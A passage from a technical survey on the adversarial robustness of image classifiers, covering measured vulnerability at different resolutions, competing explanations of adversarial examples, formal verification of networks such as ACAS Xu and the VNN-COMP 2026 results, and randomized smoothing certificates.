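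Bartoldson and colleagues predict a plateau near 90%, which is another kind of limit. They extrapolate what one training method and one family of networks would achieve with more data and computation, so a better method could exceed the plateau. Its agreement with some of the estimates above is probably a coincidence.

Their labelling study, described earlier, can also be used to correct the benchmark. Using answers from three team members and the language model GPT-4, the group judged that 727 of the 2,629 attacked images its best network misclassified no longer clearly showed the original class. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The corresponding human figure of 90.46% on all images is based on the assumption that people would correctly label the 7,371 images the network got right. It does not measure how robust people are, because the attack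 targeted the network.

### Rare errors and larger images

The sample size limits the error rates that researchers can study. A set with a probability of one in a million would contain an average of 0.03 images from the 30,000 used for testing in the half-space experiment, too few to measure its size. A classifier with that error rate could still have a robustness of at least 93.7% on CIFAR-10, because shrinking an error set never enlarges its expansion. But a safety case might need a figure much closer to 100%, and these estimates don't show whether that is possible.

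The experiments use only images of 28 by 28 or 32 by 32 pixels. Prescott and colleagues compute the principal components directly, which requires a matrix with n² entries, about 9 million for CIFAR-10 but 23 billion for ImageNet images at their usual size. Their finding that the limit is close to its maximum therefore applies to small images and would need testing again at the resolution of a vehicle's camera.

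## How vulnerability grows with input dimension in trained networks

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked trained networks to see how they behave as images grow, which estimates of the robustness limit do not show. The networks were trained on the three image collections whose volume the researchers had measured. Each network had to identify 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 30 dishes, or which of ten AI generators had made a picture.

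### The same pictures at four resolutions

The group shrank every picture to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, so the input dimension rises from 12,288 to 480,000 while the subject matter stays the same. They trained MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a classifier built on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. Each architecture came in four versions: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, one that applies JPEG compression to each image before classifying it, and one that denoises each image first. They trained a separate network for each resolution and image collection, for a total of 192.

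The attack followed the gradient in small steps and stopped as soon as the label was wrong. For each network, the group found the smallest mean squared change per value that made the network misclassify 90% of the images it had originally classified correctly. The table gives this figure and the corresponding total ℓ2 distance for the most robust of the 16 networks at each resolution.

| Images | Measure | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
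|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Mean squared change (× 10⁻⁵) | 66.7 | 10.0 | 7.36 | 4.32 |
| Seeds | Total ℓ2 distance | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food | Mean squared change (× 10⁻⁵) | 31.5 | 14.9 | 8.65 | 5.66 |
| Food | Total ℓ2 distance | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| AI generators | Mean squared change (× 10⁻⁵) | 7.11 | 3.75 | 0.648 | 0.328 |
| AI generators | Total ℓ2 distance | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

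On the food pictures, the typical change per value needed to cause an error fell from 4.5 grey levels to 1.9, so an attacker can fool the network with fainter changes when the images are larger. But the total distance to an error did not shrink, because the larger images have 39 times as many values to change.

If the images filled the cube of possible images evenly, the total distance would stay about the same and the mean squared change would fall 39-fold. Shafahi and colleagues proved that if the larger images were only small ones with repeated pixels, the change needed to defeat every classifier would not fall. The measured falls were between these two cases, at about 6-fold for food, 15-fold for seeds and 22-fold for the generators.

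The food pictures allow the cleanest comparison, because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at all four image sizes. However, its training may have been weaker for larger images. It used at most 200 attack steps of size 0.01. If that is the ℓ2 length of a step, as is usual, no training image moved further than 2 in total, and a change of that length alters each value much less, on average, in a large image. Weaker training cannot explain the whole trend, since the robustness figure for the undefended ResNet-50 also fell by a factor of 8.

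The CLIP classifiers rescale every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so the network receives the same number of values at all four resolutions. Without any defence, their figure on the food pictures still fell by a factor of 6.5, so the size of the network's own input is not the only cause.

### Forcing a chosen label

An attacker may want a specific wrong label, such as a speed limit in place of a stop sign. Averaged over target labels, forcing a specific label took 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change needed to cause any wrong label, or about 1.5 to 2 times the distance. For the hardest target label, the distance was up to 2.5 times as large.

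Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also proved a theorem for classes with bounded density on the cube. If every label occupies at least a fraction V₀ of the cube's volume, reaching a chosen label takes an extra ℓ2 distance of only about

√(ln(1/V₀)/π).

For 30 labels of equal volume this is 1.04 regardless of input dimension, so its relative importance shrinks toward zero as images grow. The measurements only partly agree. On the food pictures, the ratio of the two mean squared changes fell from 3.6 to 2.6, but the extra distance rose from 1.7 to 3.2. On the generator pictures, the ratio was higher at 400 pixels than at 64, which the group attributes to numerical fluctuations in very small changes. Real image classes are also too localised to satisfy the theorem's assumption about density.

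The group leaves open whether the growth in vulnerability comes from high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real data or the networks themselves.

### The inputs a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues look for the cause in the networks. They study class regions, which they call perceptual manifolds. A class region is the set of all inputs to which a network gives a certain label with a probability above 0.9. To sample the region for a class such as "cat", they start from noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then follow the gradient, much as an attack does, until the probability of "cat" exceeds 0.9. Pixels can change by any amount as long as their values stay between 0 and 1.

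They measure the dimension of the samples in two ways. One is the two-nearest-neighbour estimate, which they also used for photographs. The other is the participation ratio. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the variances of the samples along their principal components, it is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

If the variance is spread equally over ten directions and is zero in the rest, the ratio is 10.

| Inputs with 3,072 values | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
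|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Class region of an undefended WideResNet-28-10 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Class region of CLIP for "a photo of a cat" | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| Class regions of the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

On ImageNet, the class regions of an undefended ResNet-50 have a participation ratio above 130,000, out of a possible 150,528. CLIP's region for a string of random letters has about the same ratio as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

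Salvatore and colleagues infer that a class region this large passes close to every image, so a small change to an image is enough to move it into the region. If so, more robust networks should have class regions of lower dimension. This held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench collection, none of them trained to reduce the dimension. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% still had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and its samples looked like noise. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the regions for horse, dog and deer had ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and some samples were recognisable animals.

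### How dimension affects distance

To connect dimension with distance, the group models a class region as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in the cube of images with n values. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random values has a variance of 1/6. In the n − d directions where the ellipsoid has no width, this difference counts in full. In the other d directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond R counts.

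In the group's simulation, n is 3,072 and the radii are drawn evenly between 6 and 30, so R is about 19.3. With d = 20, the squared distance is about 509 and the distance is 22.6, the same as between two random images. With d = 3,060, they fall to about 13 and 3.6. At the full 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives a squared distance of about 11, although the paper states about 50.

Even a distance of 3.3 is about twice the largest ℓ2 change that the usual ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 allows. The model therefore shows how dimension can bring a region closer, but it does not explain the tiny distances at which attacks succeed. The result also depends on R. With R = 10, a region with all 3,072 dimensions would be 12.6 away.

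### Whether high dimension is the cause

A correlation across 18 networks does not show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust. Adversarial training could reduce both the dimension and the vulnerability, and the study did not vary the dimension alone. High dimension is also not sufficient for vulnerability. The half-space that Gilmer and colleagues drew through the MNIST digits has all 784 dimensions, yet it was 6.59 away from a typical digit.

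A more serious problem is that, because of how the images were sampled, the participation ratio partly measures robustness itself, meaning how far an image must move to change the network's answer. A million images of pure noise would have a ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the undefended network's value, and that network's samples also have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. Evidently these samples barely moved from the noise they started as, because a small change is enough to make a fragile network confident. In a robust network, the gradient has to move the image further, which gives the samples more structure. If the search had started from photographs, the fragile network's samples would have stayed close to photographs, and the ratio would probably have been near 10.

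Salvatore and colleagues found that distances from photographs to a class region correlate with distances from noise. This supports their use of noise to measure distance, but it does not show that the dimension is independent of the starting point.

The comparison with photographs is also inexact. If a network gives an image a probability above 0.9 for some class, it does the same for all images close enough to it, so strictly every class region has the full 3,072 dimensions. The set of images that people would call a cat also has full dimension, because faint noise in any direction leaves the cat recognisable, but photographs of cats are a much smaller set. The 0.9 threshold also excludes many real photographs from the region for their own class, since robust networks typically give the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70% on test images that they classify correctly.

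The measurements establish that an undefended network's class regions come close to nearly every point in the cube. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why training produces such regions.

### Predictive but fragile features

Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain many faint patterns like this and that attackers exploit them. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if this average remains positive after the worst allowed change to each image.

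The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests whether a network can learn to classify from fragile features alone. Ilyas et al. (2019) changed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then trained a new network on the changed images with those classes as labels. Almost every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for guessing.

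In another version, the old class determined the new label, so that every cat, for example, was labeled a dog. The visible content pointed consistently to the wrong answer, but the network still reached 43.7% accuracy. In a further experiment, the group rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that a robust network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some robustness.

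The strongest objection comes from Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that teach nothing useful to a network trained on them from scratch. Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragile features are therefore not the only possible cause of adversarial examples. Gabriel Goh found that robust features contribute a small part of the accuracy in the random-label version of the experiment. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are truly useful and proposes testing them across different training paradigms.

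### Boundaries close to the data manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, explain the same facts geometrically. A network's decision boundary only has to classify correctly on the data manifold, where the training images lie. They argue that the boundary moves close to the whole manifold early in training, and then bends into shallow dimples that pass just on the correct side of each group of images. An attacker can therefore cross the boundary by taking a short step off the manifold.

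They measured the average distance from test images to the boundary while training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The distance fell in the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as the model predicts, though it was already small at the start. They also approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and restricted attacks to directions along the manifold or perpendicular to it. Perpendicular attacks needed only slightly larger changes than unrestricted ones, while attacks along the manifold needed much larger changes that were meaningful to people. One of these recoloured a plane and shortened its wings to turn it into a bird.

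Part of this result would also occur with random directions, because the approximate manifold has 10 to 100 times fewer dimensions than the input space. Restricting an attack to the same number of random directions would make the necessary change about 3 to 10 times larger, while excluding those directions would hardly affect it. The distances therefore support the model only if attacks along the manifold need even larger changes than this. The visible changes to the plane are better evidence that directions along the manifold differ from those off it.

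Adversarial examples can also lie on the manifold. Trained networks made errors on the concentric spheres themselves, although the errors in the gap between them were closer, as Shamir and colleagues would expect. They can also explain Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled images, because training a new network on images moved off the manifold with their labels swapped gives it a boundary similar to the original one. Researchers still use the picture of dimples but disagree about how adversarial training changes them. Shamir and colleagues say it deepens the dimples, while Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, say it reduces them.

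### Directions that training leaves unchanged

A simple calculation shows how a trained network can remain sensitive to input directions in which its training data don't vary. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) considers data in a k-dimensional linear subspace of an n-dimensional input space. The network has one hidden layer of m units, and training adjusts only the weights into that layer.

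Each training step changes those weights by a combination of training inputs, all of which lie in the subspace. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value. In this setting, the starting weights have variance 1/n and each hidden unit contributes to the output with a weight of ±1/√m. In the most sensitive perpendicular direction, the output then changes at a rate of about

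√(a(n − k)/n),

where a is the share of hidden units that are active. If half are active and k is much smaller than n, the rate is about 0.7. Changing the output by 1 takes an ℓ2 distance of about 1.4, whether the input has 3,072 values or 150,528. Spread over more values, the same distance is a fainter change.

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) also examines the gap between input dimension and intrinsic dimension. Such results are hard to apply to photographs, mainly because a curved manifold can extend in every direction even if its intrinsic dimension is low. The CIFAR-10 training images vary at least slightly in all 3,072 directions, so training can adjust the weights in all of them, though only weakly in most.

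### Features that share directions

A layer of a network can represent more features than it has values if it gives them directions that overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. If feature i has direction vᵢ and activation aᵢ, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all other features. The sum is small on ordinary inputs because few features are active. But if 1,000 features each overlap with feature j by 0.05, an attacker who activates each of them by only 0.02 raises the reading by 1.

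Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task with a known correct answer for every input. They forced small linear networks to represent many classes in few dimensions, then used the weights to calculate the most damaging change to an input. Projected gradient descent found changes in nearly the same direction as the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. When the networks had one dimension per class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

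Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the eight classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. This weakens the case that overlapping class directions are the main cause of vulnerability in ordinary networks, which usually have room for ten classes. The undefended WideResNet-28-10, for example, has 640 values before its output layer but a robust accuracy of zero. Features in its earlier layers may still overlap. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but they have not shown that it is necessary.

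In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that compress 100 features into 20 values, they found that more superposition generally made attacks more damaging and that adversarial training reduced superposition.

No method exists to change superposition directly in larger networks, so Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet-18 networks of different robustness using sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity with a few features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activity more accurately, and Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because adversarial training could also make the activity simpler in other ways.

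### Predictions that distinguish the explanations

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, which suggests that random starting weights in unused directions are not the whole cause of vulnerability. If they were, two networks with independent starting weights would be sensitive in almost perpendicular directions, and attacks should rarely transfer between them. If networks instead learn the same fragile features, attacks should transfer best to architectures that learn those features well, and Ilyas and colleagues found this pattern across five architectures.

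Under the superposition account, adversarial examples should transfer between networks only when the data force the networks to arrange their features alike. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, the transfer rate was 98% with strongly correlated inputs and 5% with independent ones. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main fact their model does not yet explain.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, provides another way to test these explanations. It shrinks the leftover random weights in unused directions, so it should make a network more robust if those weights cause the vulnerability. Under the superposition account, strong weight decay can reduce robustness by squeezing features into fewer dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay twentyfold, the effective dimension before the output fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and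 actual attack patterns rose from 0.14 to 0.79. These figures describe the form of the attacks, so a direct test would also have to compare robust accuracy.

Adding a plain black border to every training picture would distinguish between two other explanations. The border doesn't help predict the label, so a network that is vulnerable only through predictive features should tolerate small changes to it. If training leaves the network sensitive along unused input directions, small changes to the border alone should be able to fool the network.

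The resolution experiment does not show whether the number of input values or the fine detail makes networks fragile, because larger pictures have more of both. The effect was largest on the AI-generated pictures, where the classes probably differ in faint traces left by each generator. This fits the account based on fragile features. A better test would compare real 400-pixel pictures with 64-pixel pictures smoothly enlarged to the same size. If networks trained on the enlarged pictures were just as fragile, the number of values would be responsible, and if they were more robust, the fine detail would be.

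## Proving that a network is correct over a region of inputs

An attack can fail even when the network makes errors nearby. A verifier can either prove that a property holds over a whole region of inputs or find a counterexample. The user states a condition P on the input x and a requirement Q on the output f(x), and the verifier checks whether every x that satisfies P gives an output that satisfies Q. For robustness, P confines x to a norm ball around one image, and Q requires the correct label to have the highest score. P and Q can also express requirements unrelated to small changes in the input.

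### Five inputs and written requirements

The ACAS Xu system gives unmanned aircraft turning advice when another aircraft comes too close. It was designed around a table of the best advice for each situation, but the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers. As a possible replacement, engineers trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier of the same name and tested it on these networks.

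Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. Each network outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" (stay on course) and one each for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers.

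Engineers had already tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Such tests can miss errors, as 20 million random points did on the concentric spheres. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote down ten properties to prove. The third says that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" is never the best advice. In symbols, P is

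1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960.

Here ρ is the distance to the intruder in feet, θ is the intruder's direction and ψ is its relative heading, both in radians, and the speeds are in feet per second. Q requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest of the five scores.

Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks the property applied to, taking just under eight hours in total. The first property, which limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower, was harder to prove. Reluplex took four and a half days to prove it for 41 networks and timed out on the other four.

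For the eighth property, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had also revealed this fault, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining. The second property requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but this turned out to be acceptable. The written requirement was too strict, because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice.

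None of these proofs shows that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues suggest combining the proofs with an analysis of how the aircraft move.

### Why verification is hard

A ReLU unit is linear as long as its input stays on one side of zero. If we know which side every unit's input is on, the whole network is linear, and linear programming can quickly decide whether P implies Q. But 300 units have up to 2^300 (about 10^90) combinations of sides.

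Katz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. They prove this by turning 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a verification problem. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C".

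1. Give the network one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x.
2. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, compute 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is.
3. Add up the results. The sum equals the number of clauses only if all of them are satisfied.
4. To exclude inputs between 0 and 1, compute ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) for each variable and require the result to be ½. This holds only for x = 0 and x = 1.

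Any verifier that can decide whether some input produces these outputs can also solve the puzzle. (Katz and colleagues' version of the fourth step mistakenly accepts every value between 0 and 1, but requiring the largest possible result fixes this.) A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a verifier can often avoid checking most of the combinations. Reluplex, which extends the simplex method for linear programming, lets a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input and then repairs it. It splits the problem into two cases, one for each side of zero in the unit's input, only after repairing the same unit five times.

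### Bounds and splits

A very small network shows how most current verifiers work. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units that both receive x. The output is

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5.

The output is always 0.5, but a verifier that treats the two units separately must at first allow for other values. Suppose Q requires y ≥ 0.25.

The simplest method is to calculate the range of each unit. Both units have outputs between 0 and 1, so y is at least 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. This bound is correct but too weak to prove Q, because it allows the first unit to be at its minimum while the second is at its maximum.

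Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line αx, for any α from 0 to 1. Using the lower line for the first unit and the upper line for the second gives

y ≥ αx − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (α − 0.5)x.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right side can still be as low as −0.5. The best choice, α = 0.5, gives y ≥ 0, which does not prove Q.

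The verifier now splits the problem at x = 0. If x ≥ 0, both units output x and these outputs cancel, so y = 0.5. If x ≤ 0, both output zero and y is again 0.5. Q therefore holds in both cases.

In a larger network, the verifier replaces every undecided unit with such lines and works backwards from the output to the input. It obtains a bound of the form c·x + d, where c is a list with one coefficient per input value. Over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, the smallest value of this bound is

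c·x₀ + d − ε‖c‖₁,

where ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Graphics processors can calculate this quickly for many regions at once. To prove that an image keeps its label, the verifier applies the formula to the difference between the correct label's score and each other score, and checks that the result is positive.

Combining bounds with splits gives branch and bound:

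1. Calculate a lower bound over the region.
2. If the bound is high enough to prove Q, the region is finished.
3. Otherwise, run an attack inside the region. If it finds a violation of Q, the property is false.
4. If neither step settles the region, split it in two and repeat for both parts. The split either fixes the sign of one undecided unit's input or halves the range of one input value.

The property is proved when every region is finished. Each round of splitting can double the number of regions, so 30 rounds can produce a billion. Loose bounds make this worse, because a wide range in an early layer leaves more units undecided in later ones. But one split can settle many units, as it did in the small example. Katz and colleagues often found that the bounds settled all the remaining units after about 10% had been split.

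Splitting the input ranges works well when a network has few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 regions. Halving the range of each of 150,528 pixel values would give about 10^45,313 regions, so verifiers for images mostly split on the network's units instead.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

An ordinarily trained network usually has too many undecided units for a proof to succeed, even in a small norm ball. Certified training calculates bounds during training and adjusts the weights to minimise an upper limit on the loss over the whole ball, rather than the loss under attack. The limit often comes from simple ranges like those in the first method above. These ranges are loose for most networks, but training can find weights that make them tight enough for a proof.

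These weights give lower accuracy on ordinary images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six networks trained with a recent method that combines the loss under attack with the loss from ranges. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

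| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
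| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At a radius of 8/255, the certified networks are about 36 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best network on the RobustBench leaderboard. They are proven correct on about half as many images as that network classifies correctly under attack. Part of the difference is due to the leaderboard network being much larger. Certified training has still improved on the older small network described at the start, raising accuracy on unaltered images by 12 to 13 points and proven accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

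The undecided images make it hard to compare networks. At 2/255, the true robust accuracy of the wide CIFAR-10 network could be from 60.28% to 74.61%, while that of the narrower one is between 66.04% and 72.62%. The wide network might therefore be more robust, although its certified accuracy is lower. Across all six networks, the verifier ran for nearly five weeks of computing time on the 2,994 images it could not decide.

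### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run verifiers on the same problems, using rented computers of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that seven tools competed that year. Thirteen competed in 2026.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, scores nothing if it fails to decide, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems.

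α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2025, came first with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound, and its name refers partly to the adjustable slope α in the example above. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%. Vibecheck was close behind with 3,108 problems. Researchers at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

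The competition also included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then calculates bounds without splitting. It solved 46% of all problems and about half of the ACAS Xu problems.

The ACAS Xu benchmark applies the ten properties from 2017 to the same 45 networks, which makes 186 problems. The tools α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Reluplex had needed an average of more than two and a half hours per network for the first property and had failed to solve the seventh.

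The table compares ACAS Xu with the benchmarks on images and gives the results of α,β-CROWN.

| Benchmark | Input values | Proved | Counterexamples | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 47 | 100% of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 80% of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% of 200 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% of 200 |
| Certified networks from the previous table | 3,072 or more | 27 | 11 | 63.3% of 60 |
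| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 80% of 45 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 100% of 18 |

These shares do not estimate how often a proof succeeds on a typical image, because the benchmarks' designers selected the problems. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, they removed images that a basic bound calculation could verify. At least half of the problems on certified networks had previously taken the verifier over 100 seconds or gone unsolved.

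VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, with 138 million weights. α,β-CROWN solved all its verification problems, but there were only 18, and some allowed just one pixel to change. Changing one pixel varies three input values and leaves most of the network's 13.6 million ReLU units fixed as active or inactive. The result therefore shows that a verifier can handle a network of this size, but it provides little evidence about norm balls in which every pixel can change.

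No tool proved any of the traffic-sign images robust, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of 45 problems. This is discouraging for a task related to driving, but the networks were unusual because most of their weights could only be +1 or −1.

### Whether a proof holds when the network runs

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the results. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, so subtracting 100 million afterward gives 0. Doing the subtraction first gives the correct answer, 1. Because different machines may calculate in different orders, the same network can produce slightly different outputs on each. If the proven margin between two labels is very small, rounding could change which one the network chooses.

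*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) revised the language in which users write P and Q for verifiers. Users now declare a number type for every input and output, whereas the old version gave them no way to specify which kind of numbers a verifier should assume. But ONNX, the usual file format for networks, still has no formal definition of what its operations compute.

Rounding can also make the checking program wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a published program that certifies images using a limit on how fast a network's output can change. When the weights were very small, rounding made the program calculate a limit of zero, as though no change to the image could affect the output.

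An ordinary programming error in the same program had similar effects. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The program then certified 98.42% of 10,000 handwritten digits at a large radius, but the group found adversarial examples for 8,682 of them. They wrote a replacement that calculates with exact fractions and proved its code correct, although the network it certifies still runs with rounded numbers.

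VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 because of rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Under the new rule, the input must satisfy P exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software, and the output must violate Q exactly. If the output violates Q only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to penalise tools that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this software also rounds, so borderline cases may still depend on its rounding.

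The organisers have no similar check for proofs, so they count a proof as correct unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT received the top score, although it solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 problems and had ten results elsewhere marked as wrong. Its proofs might be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples and warned that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers.

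Other benchmarks test directly whether verifiers give wrong answers. One contains 100 logic puzzles with known answers, converted into networks much as in the NP-completeness proof. α,β-CROWN solved all 100, while SuperSimple had 14 answers marked wrong. Another contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find, and α,β-CROWN had one result marked wrong on it. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

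### From five inputs to 150,000

The methods for ACAS Xu also work on image networks, but the computation is harder. The difficulty depends more on how many units the region leaves undecided than on the number of inputs. When every pixel can change, the term ε‖c‖₁ adds up the effects of 150,528 values instead of the five in ACAS Xu, so the bounds loosen and more units remain undecided. Smaller regions, certified training and faster computers all help. For large image classifiers, researchers often use certificates based on random noise or on limits to how fast the output can change.

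P is also harder to state for image networks than for ACAS Xu. Each ACAS Xu input is a physical quantity, so engineers can describe a whole class of encounters with a few inequalities. The seventh property, for example, covers every angle, all distances up to 60,760 feet and all speeds in the networks' range. The original table also gives the intended advice. A single pixel value has no such meaning, and nobody can write inequalities on 150,528 pixel values that hold for all images showing a stop sign and no others. Verifiers of image networks therefore usually work with a norm ball around one labelled photograph.

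One way to return to a few meaningful inputs is to place an image generator in front of the network. A VNN-COMP benchmark does this for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 problems, but its proofs cover only the images the generator can produce. A real runway may look different, and the people who write P have to describe what the camera could see there.

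## Certificates for large image classifiers

A verifier must track a region of inputs through every layer of a network, which gets harder as the network grows. Two other kinds of certificate avoid this problem. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's predictions on noisy copies of an image, so it works with networks of any size or design. Lipschitz certificates require a network built so that its output cannot change faster than a known rate. Both usually certify a radius in ℓ2 distance.

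### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work on smoothing relies on. They start from an ordinary network, the base classifier, and add normal noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image. The smoothed classifier gives whichever label the base classifier gives most often to such noisy copies. To certify an image:

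1. Make 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Make 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that label. (Reusing the first 100 would overstate its share, because they decided the winner.)
3. Calculate a lower bound p on the label's true share of the vote that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above ½, return the label with the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

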